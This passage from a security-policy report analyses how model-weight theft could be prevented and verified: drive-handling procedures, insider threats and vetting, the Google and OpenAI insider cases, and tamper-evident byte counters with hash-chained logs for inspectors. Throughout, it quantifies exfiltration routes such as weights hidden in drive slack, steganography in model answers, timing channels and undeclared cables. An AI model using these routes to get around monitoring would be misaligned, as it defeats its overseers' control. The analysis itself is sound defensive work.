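To do better, the owner needs a procedure that accounts for the contents as well as the drive. It could look like this:

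1. Two people register a blank drive.
2. A machine that neither of them controls encrypts the approved files with a key for this drive only. It fills the remaining space with random data from a recorded seed and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole drive.
3. Two couriers take the sealed drive and sign for it at each handover.
4. The recipient checks the seal, the hash and the random data.
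5. After importing the files, the recipient destroys the key and reports what happened to the drive.

A matching hash shows that the data on the drive arrived unchanged, but somebody may still have copied it on the way. Such a copy is useless without the key, and it stays useless after the recipient destroys the key, unless somebody stole the key earlier.

The random data matters because an 8 TB drive with 3 TB of files on it has room for another full copy of the model. Encrypted weights look random, so the recipient has to regenerate the random data from the seed to be sure that no weights are hidden in it. This check can still miss data in the spare memory that solid-state drives use to replace worn-out cells, which the computer can't see and which adds several percent to the drive's capacity. On an 8 TB drive, 7 percent is 560 GB, and a thief who could modify the drive's internal software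 might hide a compressed copy there.

Frequent shipments also make unexplained drives more likely. If couriers exchanged training data between two sites every day, as in the draft's speculative example, they would carry 730 drives a year. If the paperwork went wrong for one drive in 1,000, the owner would have a 52 percent chance of at least one unexplained drive each year. With four shipments a year, the chance would be 0.4 percent.

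Most missing drives will probably turn out to be misplaced, so staff learn to treat a missing drive as a clerical error. This is a problem because one drive can hold the entire model, whereas a 1 percent error in the chat service's byte count hides only about 1 GB a day.

### What different insiders can alter

An insider is someone with legitimate access to the owner's systems or buildings. The risk they pose depends on what they can reach and which records they can change.

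| Insider | What they can do | Evidence they can't easily change |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who can read the weights | Copy them to a drive or try to send them out | Byte counts, door logs, drive ledger |
| Administrator of the cap or the logs | Raise the cap, delete entries | A recorder on a passive tap that someone else runs |
| Data-centre or cloud technician | Remove drives, attach devices, lay a cable around the cap | Alarms that servers send to the owner's own staff |
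| Supplier | Alter equipment before delivery or during a repair | Tests on arrival, records from another supplier's equipment |

A researcher who sends weights out over the network is still subject to the bandwidth cap and the byte count, so removable drives are the easier route. An administrator may have no access to the weights, but could raise the cap for an outside hacker who has access.

Technicians can get at the hardware. Disk encryption protects the weights if someone removes a disk, but the chips that run the model have to work with unencrypted weights. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that decrypt the weights only internally and resist physical tampering, for example by erasing sensitive data. Current products fall short of this. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on protections in the server's main processor, and commercial security designs exclude physical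 attacks from their scope.

Suppliers are a harder problem, because a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. Under the draft, owners would inspect critical parts, for instance with X-rays, and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. If somebody had altered one chip in a batch of 1,000 and the owner tested 100, the sample would have a 10 percent chance of including the altered chip, and a careful attacker would have made sure that it passed the test.

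### Two-party approval and separate duties

Anthropic described its two-party control for weights in 2025. An employee who needs access has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Each request leaves a record of who asked, who agreed and why, and a hacker who steals one account can't reach the weights with that account alone. But the second person doesn't necessarily watch what the employee does after access is approved. A one-hour permission would be long enough for someone at the server to fill a 3 TB drive.

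The SL5 draft also requires two people to authorise operations on the weights or their encryption keys, and at least one must have the highest clearance. One way to enforce this is to split a key. To split a 256-bit key K, a computer generates 256 random bits, A, for the first person and gives the second person

B = K ⊕ A

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Combining A and B this way recovers the key K. Either part alone is a random number that reveals nothing about K.

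Requiring two people helps a lot if dishonest employees are rare and act independently. Suppose 50 people have the highest clearance, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal. The chance that at least one is willing is about 5 percent, but the chance that at least two are is only 0.12 percent. But a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee may try to recruit a second, so the real chance of two could be much higher.

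NIST suggests rotating the pairs. If a computer picks each person's partner at random every week from the other 49, two conspirators are still paired about once a year, so rotation delays them but doesn't stop them if they wait.

Two-party approval also fails if one person can fill both roles. The owner should make sure that nobody who can read the weights also manages the cap, keeps the logs or the drive ledger, or approves access requests. The login system is often the weak point because its administrators can give themselves any role, so changes to those permissions also need two people's approval.

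### Vetting the people with access

Thiergart and colleagues propose assigning every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 (ordinary company access) to SenL-5 (custodians of the weights). The obligations increase with the level.

| Level | Obligations it adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
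| SenL-4 | Giving notice of travel, accepting dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the applicant and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal-record checks to close observation of what custodians do on sensitive systems.

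The draft calls this the strongest approximation of government clearance that a private company can manage, but expresses doubt that it is enough. A company can use only records it may lawfully obtain, and its opponent at this level is a foreign intelligence service. Companies may therefore need the government's help, through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Whether they do is one of the draft's three main open questions. The draft also leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens, and how much monitoring is possible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

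### Which insiders Anthropic's standard covered

In May 2025, the month it activated its level 3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders those protections had to stop. Anthropic (2026) describes the 14 May change as a minor revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

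Anthropic counted people as sophisticated insiders if they had standing access to systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access. The change excluded these insiders from the standard, which still covered other employees. It therefore left out the people who could steal the weights most easily, although two-party control also applied to them. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the exclusion may no longer apply in this form.

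In late 2025, a critic publicly argued that Anthropic was breaking this policy. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, yet the weights were in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers. The critic thought this unlikely, estimating about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

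Anthropic staff replied that the company applied its level 3 protections in every environment, including cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. They also said the May revision had put the critic's scenario out of scope, and they doubted that the cloud companies would try it.

The critic and a member of Anthropic's staff then disagreed about the word "insider". The critic took it to mean Anthropic's own employees. The staff member read it as including people at partner companies, but only those with authorised access to the weights. That reading doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the standard would still have to stop a data-centre manager who has no such authorisation. The staff member guessed that such a manager would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but wasn't confident. The wording seems to support the critic, since the footnote that defines insider risk is attached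 to the phrase "internal employees".

Outsiders can't easily settle the technical question. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its employees can log in to a customer's machine, and that an outside security firm has reviewed the design. The critic answered that attackers with physical access to the hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. The SL5 draft's remark about physical attacks supports the critic, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a theft of this kind.

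A cap on outbound bandwidth wouldn't stop a cloud technician from carrying Anthropic's model weights out of the building on a drive. The evidence would be in the cloud company's door logs and drive ledger, which a dishonest executive there could alter.

### The Google and OpenAI cases

Linwei Ding, then a software engineer at Google, took confidential documents about the hardware and software the company uses to train large AI models. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning. By then he had negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. The SL5 draft's rules on foreign contacts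 and second jobs address this situation, but they depend partly on employees reporting themselves.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. By comparison, an engineer who pleaded guilty to stealing missile-detection technology received 46 months, the Justice Department announced.

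MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction, and ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the government is appealing to have the espionage counts restored. At trial, his lawyer argued that he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

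The files left through Google's network, so network records could help in this case. Evidence at the trial dated the uploads to within a month, which suggests that logs or account records survived. But the police didn't arrest Ding until March 2024, 11 months after the last of those uploads.

A bandwidth cap would have made no difference. As plain text, 2,000 pages are about 6 MB, which the chat service's 16 Mbit/s link could carry in three seconds. Technical drawings would make the files larger, but still far smaller than a model's weights. Ding would have had to upload about 0.8 GB every day to take a 300 GB compressed copy of the weights over the same year. Careful byte accounting at a service of that size would have a good chance of revealing those uploads.

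The OpenAI case involved no known network transfer. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors allege that the engineer hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's account. OpenAI staff found the device in a USB port on the back of a television on about 30 September, roughly two days after somebody installed it. Camera footage showed the engineer near the room on several dates, and prosecutors say the engineer had used a workplace software tool to ask about meeting rooms and their calendars.

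The engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, and is presumed innocent unless proven guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

The main evidence prosecutors have described came from the discovery of the device, the cameras and the questions typed into the workplace tool. Outbound traffic logs would not reveal a recorder that stores sound for someone to collect later. Regular searches for surveillance devices, which Anthropic included in its 2024 security plans, are better suited to this threat. An owner who disables USB ports on servers should also consider the televisions and printers in the same building.

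## Making the record credible to an outside inspector

Suppose a company has promised a regulator that a model will stay in one country, and later decides to send a copy abroad. Its engineers can lift the bandwidth cap for a minute, which is long enough to send the whole 3 TB file over a 400 Gbit/s line. They can then edit the flow log and have the company's security officer approve it. All the records would look normal, because the company's staff control every instrument that produces them.

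An inspector needs readings that the operator can't alter. The operator, in turn, has reason to suspect that a monitor a foreign government attaches to its main cable might copy customers' data or shut the service down. Both parties therefore need to be able to trust the monitor, even though each expects the other to cheat.

### What the verification proposals would record

Most plans for verifying international AI agreements focus on whether somebody is using chips to train a forbidden model, and deal with stolen or smuggled weights only in passing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Seven include on-site inspections of data centres, five include tamper-proof cameras, five include limits on bandwidth or latency (the delay on a link), and four include external devices to monitor chips.

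*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, none of which monitors network traffic. The inspectors it describes would count chips, read activity logs stored on the chips and check security measures. The paper lists hidden hardware and doctored logs as ways to deceive these inspectors, and an operator who wanted to copy weights out could use both.

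*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists keeping weights in the data centre where training took place as one mechanism, and rates it as moderately feasible within one to five years. It notes that the security would have to withstand insiders from the country that operates the site.

It expresses much more confidence in slowing the links between groups of chips, which it says could be ready in under a year. Each link would have a physical switch with a slow setting of about 1 Mbit/s and a fast one of about 400 Gbit/s, and inspectors and cameras would check its position. Loading a large model at the slow setting would take about 75 days, so the operator could use the fast setting occasionally, for example once every 48 hours.

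That exception is tolerable when the aim is to prevent secret training, which needs a fast link for weeks. But it would defeat a limit meant to keep weights inside, because a full copy could be sent out in only a minute at the fast setting. Loading models through hardware that only lets data in would avoid the problem.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching taps to the links between servers or even between single chips. Traffic on those links might reach 100 GB to 1 TB per second, enough to fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds or less, so a tap could keep only random samples. A recorder at the outer boundary of a site with a low bandwidth cap can keep all the traffic.

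Cankaya and colleagues designed their monitor for that outer boundary. It would hash all data entering or leaving and give the inspector only the hashes. Their design builds partly on the "digital perimeters" that Harack and colleagues (2025) proposed, which would also commit an operator to a record of its traffic.

| Proposal | What it would record | Who would control the equipment | Readiness |
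|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Chip counts, chip activity logs, security measures | Inspectors on visits or stationed at the site | Arms control offers precedents for inspections |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Speed setting of each link | The operator, watched by inspectors and cameras | Under a year for slow links, 1 to 5 years for keeping weights in place |
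| Baker and colleagues | Samples of data passing between servers or chips | Both sides, which vet the devices together | Needs substantial research first |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Hashes of all data crossing the boundary | Each side supplies parts and watches the other's | A design; a first device would cost about as much as a small team for a few months |

### Searching for undeclared links

Installing a traffic counter has to start with an inspection of the building, because even a perfect counter on one cable can't show that the weights stayed inside if data can leave through another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms and pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centres. Construction is also the best time to look for cable ducts, before the builders pour concrete over them.

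In an existing building, inspectors have to trace every cable that crosses the outer wall, including those for power, telephones and fire alarms. When an optical fibre disappears into a wall, they can connect a reflectometer, which sends a pulse of light down the fibre and times the reflections. This shows the fibre's length and often the location of any splices, but inspectors can't use it to find a fibre if nobody has shown them an end.

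A single-purpose building is easier to search. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises against putting AI data centres on the same site as other computing or sensitive military facilities, because inspections of a military site could expose secrets and other computers make power readings harder to interpret. A separate site also has fewer cables for inspectors to account for.

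Radio and laser links need no cable, and a transmitter that is switched off emits nothing for a search team to detect. Shielding works better than searching because it blocks signals from transmitters that the search missed. The same proposal suggests enclosing each group of chips in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Facilities built to the SL5 draft would already have shielding, and an inspector could rely on it after testing it independently.

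The draft's escort rule suits a foreign inspector less well, because the operator's staff would accompany the inspector everywhere. Nuclear inspectors have worked with escorts for decades, so the rule could still work, but the inspector would have to be free to choose which doors to open.

Repeat visits are a weak defence against an undeclared link, because the link needs to exist only briefly. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. If a data centre's operator connected a hidden cable for one day in a year, inspectors making 18 surprise visits to the site would have about a 5 percent chance of arriving on that day. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections at short notice, but these could also miss the cable, because the operator can unplug it in seconds.

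Inspectors who stay at the site permanently have a much better chance. Wasil and colleagues point out that START I, an arms control treaty, provided for continuous monitoring of certain facilities. Cameras on cable entries and network rooms can cover places where no inspector is present, as long as the inspector can tell whether the operator has tampered with them.

### Building and sealing the monitor

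After the search, all permitted traffic should run through one slow link. The simplest monitor is a byte counter attached to that link. A passive optical splitter sends a small share of the light to the counter without needing power or delaying the traffic. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, stops the counter from sending anything back along the operator's line. If the splitter sits outside the operator's encryption, the counter receives only encrypted data, which it can still count.

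Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides agree on a single open design that is as simple as possible. The operator would scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample. Suppose the inspector delivers 20 identical counters, and the operator installs one at random and dismantles the other 19. If the inspector has hidden a transmitter in one of them, the operator has a 95 percent chance of finding it and a 5 percent chance of installing it. The operator is certain to catch an inspector who tampers with two or more, if the examination can reveal the change.

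That condition is hard to meet for complex chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chip designs and manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. For instance, an opponent might alter the chemical doping of a few transistors, which a software update cannot fix. This is a good reason to use a device that only counts rather than a processor that both sides have to trust.

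Once the operator has installed the counter, someone could tamper with it. The IAEA uses uniquely numbered seals, and its inspectors examine them for signs of opening. Each side could put its own seal on the counter's enclosure. If a seal is broken, the inspector can no longer rely on the readings since the last check, but the seal doesn't stop a transfer.

A tap also can't stop traffic when the counter fails. On a 400 Gbit/s line, a one-minute power cut at the counter could hide a full copy of the weights. The inspector could put the counter directly in the path of the data, so that traffic stops whenever it fails, but this would let a foreign authority shut down the operator's business. Baker and colleagues warn about verification tools that double as enforcement tools and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. With a slow link, the parties can keep the tap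 and avoid this problem, because at 10 Mbit/s an hour without readings hides at most 4.5 GB.

The inspector has to guard the slow link as carefully as the counter, by checking the link's parts on arrival, sealing it and pointing a camera at it. Otherwise the operator could briefly swap in a faster part.

### Signing the records and chaining them together

Every hour, the counter can produce a short record of the time, the running total of bytes and the condition of the seals. It signs each record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The operator's own equipment adds a second signature if its reading agrees, so neither side can invent a record alone.

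To fix the order of the records, the counter links them with hashes:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ recordₙ)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Each hash therefore depends on the latest record and, through the previous hash, on all earlier ones. If the operator later changes record 500 from 3 TB to 3 GB, the 500th hash and every hash after it change. The inspector compares the new hashes with the copies received at the time and finds the first one that differs.

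The operator and the inspector each need a complete copy of the log. Having its own copy protects the operator against an inspector who alters the log to invent a violation. Hourly records of 200 bytes add up to less than 2 MB a year, so storage isn't an obstacle.

The inspector should receive each hash as soon as the counter computes it. If the operator could hold the hashes back and had extracted the counter's secret key, it could rebuild the whole chain around false figures. Prompt delivery prevents the operator from rewriting past records, though it could still use a stolen key to forge the counter's signature on later ones. The inspector would also notice a missing hourly report at once.

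However, a signature protects only the figure that the counter recorded. Suppose the counter correctly reports 97 GB for a day on which the operator sent another 3 TB through a fibre behind a false wall. The record would still carry valid signatures from both sides and fit into the chain, because cryptography can show that nobody changed the figure afterwards but not that the counter was attached to every cable.

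A counter can miss data even when it is on the right cable. One optical fibre can carry dozens of signals in different colours of light, and a counter tuned to one colour doesn't register the others. A device that reads the permitted signal and retransmits it as a new signal removes the extra colours, but it must sit in the path of the data. The operator might also feed the counter a dummy signal while sending the real traffic through another fibre.

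The inspector can catch some of the ways an operator could falsify the record by placing a second counter at the far end of the line, beyond the operator's property, and comparing the totals. The inspector can also check the operator's counter with unannounced test transfers, as an honest owner would. Neither method reveals a cable that the inspector doesn't know about, and no counter records copies that left before it was installed.

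### Keeping customers' data and trade secrets private

Operators have good reasons not to hand over traffic records. A competitor who knew that the hypothetical public chat service's traffic totals 97 GB a day could work out that it writes roughly 770 million answers a day. Hourly totals could reveal a product test or a government emergency. A flow log can identify customers and the hours they work, and a decrypted recording contains their conversations.

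An agreement could handle this in three ways, which differ in how much the inspector can learn:

| Method | What the inspector receives | When it is useful | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals only | Bytes per period, or whether the total stayed within the budget | When normal traffic is much smaller than a usable copy | Says nothing about what the data was |
| Sealed logs | Hashes at the time, then the results of checks on selected records | When traffic is larger than a copy | The operator must keep all the data for years |
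| Jointly controlled machine | A verdict, which can be a single yes or no | When a check needs the weights or customers' text | Both sides must trust the machine |

Totals are enough for an internal research site with a budget of 30 GB a year, and the inspector doesn't need the exact figure. A monthly yes-or-no report on whether the running total is still within the budget would support the counting argument and reveal almost nothing about the research.

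The public chat service sends 300 GB, the size of a compressed copy of the weights, in about three days. After that, even a correct total can't rule out theft, and the inspector has to check what was sent. Checking only the total is the most private method, but it therefore fails for the services with the most customer data to protect.

#### Sealed logs

In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator keeps the original data and the inspector keeps the hashes. The inspector can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. The operator can't substitute more innocent-looking data, because its hash would be different. The data goes to a separate, secure facility for checking, so the inspector doesn't read it directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a related idea, cryptographic escrow, in which a country commits to its full account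 at the start and reveals it piece by piece as talks progress.

Each side can check the other's equipment. The inspector relies on the processor that computes the hashes. A splitter on the line to the inspector gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The operator also runs a device that evens out the timing of the hashes, in case the processor encodes information in small delays. The inspector uses a splitter behind that device to check whether it changed the hashes.

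Some fields in a packet's header need unpredictable values, and whoever picks the values could use them to send hidden data. The two sides therefore pick them together. Each generates a random number, and they exchange hashes of the numbers. They then reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit. Each side committed to its number before seeing the other's, so neither can steer the result, and it is random as long as one side is honest.

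The inspector might try to recover the data by guessing. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, a computer could hash every candidate almost instantly and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could compute 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, enough to try every sequence of three tokens, or every sequence of six if only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over many packets at once.

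Hashing traffic in larger blocks also saves space. In the paper's deliberately wasteful example, 100,000 processors send every token in its own packet. The operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, plus another 200 petabytes of hashes. The operator's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which the paper estimates is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. For the chat service, one hash per megabyte of traffic would give the inspector only about 3 MB a day. But each megabyte contains around 8,000 compressed answers, so a single challenge would send thousands of customers' texts to the checking facility.

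The inspector needs to make only a small number of challenges. If the operator disguised a 300 GB copy as ordinary blocks of answers, those blocks would make up 0.85 percent of the service's yearly traffic. An inspector who opened 540 blocks at random would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one false block. To recognise it as false, the inspector would still have to re-run the requests, subject to the limits on hidden data described earlier.

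An operator may also report that it has lost the data. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear inspectors may do. But disks fail, and if an honest operator loses one block in 1,000, there is a 42 percent chance that at least one of 540 challenges will be for a missing block. The agreement has to tolerate a few losses but far fewer than 0.85 percent, or the operator could send out a compressed copy and claim to have lost all the blocks that contained it.

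#### A jointly controlled machine

Those checks have to run on a computer that neither side can misuse. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" of computers that the inspector provides, secures and runs. The operator controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, searches people for storage devices when they leave and limits how much data can come out. Baker and colleagues cite Greenblatt's upload limits for this last measure, which here protects the operator's secrets from the inspector.

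The operator's secrets are safer when the cluster outputs less information. If it reports only whether each of 540 checks passed, it reveals 540 bits. Human inspectors would need more information to follow up a suspicious result, and the two sides would have to agree on how much. AI agents might eventually do this work, because the parties could wipe the agents' memory afterwards, but Baker and colleagues think it is unclear when agents will be reliable enough.

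The inspector's cluster needs a copy of the weights to re-run a model's answers. If the cluster is in another country, the operator has to send the full weights abroad, which is the kind of transfer the inspection is meant to rule out. Putting the cluster inside the operator's facility avoids this, but the inspector then has to protect its computers in a building the operator owns.

An agreement could combine these methods, using totals for quiet research sites, and sealed logs with an on-site cluster for busy services.

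### How soon inspectors could rely on such a monitor

The case for acting soon is that a byte counter has a simple job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, so inspectors and cameras could make up for imperfect devices. Cankaya and colleagues point out that stock exchanges already use network taps to record trades precisely, even though some traders try to hide what they do. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt exchange, has dozens. Even the software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 Mbit/s, more than twice the speed of the chat service's capped link, but they have yet to test the complete design in hardware.

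Baker and colleagues are more cautious. After interviewing 18 experts, they concluded that opponents could probably get around technical monitoring until research makes substantial progress, and that most of the problems they list were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. But inspectors would use their taps for a much harder task, working out from samples of traffic what thousands of chips were computing. A counter on one slow line doesn't require this. A trustworthy counter seems realistic within a year or two of serious work, but a system that checks the content of a busy public service seems much less so.

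Koopmanschap and Barten think permanent inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network use would be enough at declared sites, because the authorities can switch off the whole facility if doubts remain. A shutdown can enforce an agreement about training, since chips can't train without power, but it doesn't secure weights, which stay readable on an unpowered drive. It also can't bring back a copy that has already left.

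Sceptics can argue that a state that owns the land, licenses the builders and commands the police can always hide another route out. None of the proposals makes so strong a claim, but they leave much of this objection unanswered. The design by Cankaya and colleagues assumes that physical monitoring has closed every other route. They call closing those routes a separate challenge and compare it to an insider threat in which the operator tries to communicate secretly with its own hardware.

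People who know about a hidden route might reveal it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that whistleblowers are valuable because they can tell foreign inspectors things the inspectors could not otherwise learn. It would use interviews mainly as spot checks. Evidence from insiders works best against large projects. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of talking, the chance that at least one did would be 94 percent. Five people could lay a cable and copy a file, and the chance that at least one of them talked would be only 5 percent.

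The inspector is also unlikely to find the copy at its destination. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. The 3 TB model would fit in the memory of about 40 of these chips, which would draw around 40 kilowatts and could be housed in an ordinary office building. An inspector with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on searching the original site and talking to its staff than on a better counter.

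## Judging the claim that no full copy left

Suppose an operator tells an inspector that no full copy of the 3 TB model left its facility in the past 180 days. As evidence, it offers a 10 Mbit/s cap on its only declared outbound link, which the inspector has tested. In that time the link could have carried

10 million bits per second × 15.55 million seconds ÷ 8 = 19.4 TB

That is more than six copies of the file, or about 100 copies at 188 GB each, the size after 16-fold compression. The cap alone therefore doesn't support the claim. It would have ruled out a full-size copy for the first 28 days and a compressed copy for only the first 42 hours.

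### Why the same cap proves less every month

To rule out a compressed copy, the inspector has to show that less than 188 GB of unexplained data left during the 180 days. Spread evenly, that is about 96 kbit/s, or 1 percent of the cap. The longer the period, the smaller the leak has to be:

| Period the claim covers | Data the cap lets out | Average leak that adds up to a 188 GB copy |
|---|---|---|
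| 30 days | 3.2 TB | 579 kbit/s |
| 180 days | 19.4 TB | 96 kbit/s |
| 1 year | 39 TB | 48 kbit/s |
| 2 years | 79 TB | 24 kbit/s |

A company guarding against thieves can accept this, because its cap only has to delay them long enough for the company to respond, as the blog post *text compression can help secure model weights* notes. But an inspector who reads the records after 180 days is too late to interrupt any copying. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues would set the limit so that copying the weights out is infeasible within "acceptable time scales", so somebody has to choose the time scale first. To rely on a cap alone for two years, an operator would need to set it at 24 kbit/s.

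The alternative is a cumulative budget that never resets. Redwood Research would keep a slow cable as a backup in case the counting failed. To judge the 180-day claim, the inspector needs the running total from a counter both sides trust, and then an account of what the counted bytes were.

### Adding up the ways out

Suppose the facility serves a limited group of customers and the counter shows 1.8 TB for the 180 days, or 10 GB a day. That total rules out an uncompressed copy over that link but leaves room for nine compressed ones.

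The operator's logs account for all but 9 GB of the traffic, with 1,600 GB of compressed answers and about 190 GB of known overhead. A thief could also have hidden data in the answers, which contain about 8.5 trillion tokens at 1.5 bits per token. The inspector also has to allow for data leaving through packet timing, physical signals and drives. The next table adds up the most that could have left by each route, using the limits worked out earlier.

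| Route | Poor controls | Good controls |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes missing from the logs | 90 GB (5% of traffic) | 9 GB (0.5% of traffic) |
| Data hidden in logged answers | 1,600 GB (nobody re-runs any) | 92 GB (trusted server re-runs a sample) |
| Packet timing and order | 6 GB | 1 GB |
| Radio, light and other signals | 580 GB (no shielding) | 1 GB (shielding cuts the rate to a thousandth) |
| Drives and memory cards | 8,000 GB (one missing 8 TB drive) | 0 GB (operator accounts for every drive) |
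| Total | 10,300 GB | 103 GB |

With poor controls, the missing drive accounts for more than three-quarters of the total. If the drive is found with its seal intact and the inspector is satisfied that it never left, data hidden in answers makes up most of the remaining 2.3 TB. With good controls, hidden data is nine-tenths of the total, so a stricter check of the answers would help much more than a better byte counter.

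The good controls leave a margin of 85 GB below the 188 GB copy. One 128 GB memory card that the guards missed would exceed that margin, so the zero for drives isn't comparable with the other figures. If guards have a 2 percent chance of missing a 1 TB card, adding 2 percent of its capacity, or 20 GB, to the total would be misleading. The sum would still look safe, even though a single missed card could hold the whole model. An inspector should report the chance of a missed drive separately.

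The margin also depends on how small a usable copy can be. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that some small models got gradually worse at predicting text as they were compressed, and sharply worse only at around 0.1 bits per parameter. At that level the 3 TB model would shrink to 38 GB, and the claim would fail even with good controls. Nobody has shown a large model working at that size, so 188 GB seems a reasonable threshold for now. But the inspector should state the threshold in the finding, because better compression could later invalidate it.

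### What a check of the answers can miss

The 92 GB figure assumes that re-running limits hidden data to 0.5 percent of what freely chosen tokens could carry. As described earlier, a thief who also writes the prompts may get more than three times as much through. That would be about 300 GB, enough for a compressed copy. A cheating operator can easily pose as a customer, so the inspector would want to know where the prompts came from.

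An operator could also pass the check by writing a piece of the weights as text in a prompt and asking the model to repeat it. A trusted server that re-runs the request would get the same answer and find nothing wrong. Rinberg and colleagues note that their method offers no protection if the model reveals its own weights as intended behavior. The repeated text would look like gibberish unless the operator disguised it, so a perplexity filter is useful here, though it is weak against subtle hiding. The inspector could also reject prompts that didn't arrive over the monitored incoming link.

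A small leak may go undetected even if the inspector checks for 180 days instead of one. The running score that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose tends to grow only when suspicious differences exceed its allowance for honest rounding errors, so a thief who stays within the allowance can continue indefinitely. An operator that updates its software every two weeks would also need about a dozen calibrations in 180 days, each on traffic that the inspector has reason to believe is honest.

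### Copies from before the counter started

Suppose the operator finished training the model two months before the inspector installed the counter. A gigabit line could have sent out a full copy in less than seven hours during that time, and the 180 days of readings afterwards would be the same whether or not it had. No later record can rule out a copy sent during those two months.

A gap in the record is easier to make up for when inspecting nuclear material than when inspecting model weights. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium in Iran since June 2025. If its inspectors regain access, they can measure the material and see whether any is missing. Copying weights removes nothing from the data centre, so an inspector who returns after a gap cannot tell whether somebody copied them by checking that they are all still there.

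The best remedy is to start monitoring before training begins, when the weights are still random numbers and no copy worth having exists. Redwood Research suggests letting people and equipment move freely while a data centre is under construction and restricting movement once training begins. Monitoring from the start also covers the checkpoints that a developer saves during training.

The starting date has to be earlier if the developer builds the new model from an older one, because a recipient with the older weights may need only the differences between the two. The inspector therefore also needs the older model's history and some evidence that the new model came from the declared training run. Baker and colleagues list checking the training run as a separate task, and one way to do it is to re-run parts of the training.

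### Copies from other sites

An operator may also hold the weights somewhere it hasn't declared. If the weights stay in the data centre where training took place, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes, a monitoring party knows every place where the model can run. Each permitted transfer to another building adds a place to monitor. An operator with enough chips could achieve the same effect without moving any weights out of the declared facility, by using the same code and data to train a nearly identical model at a secret site.

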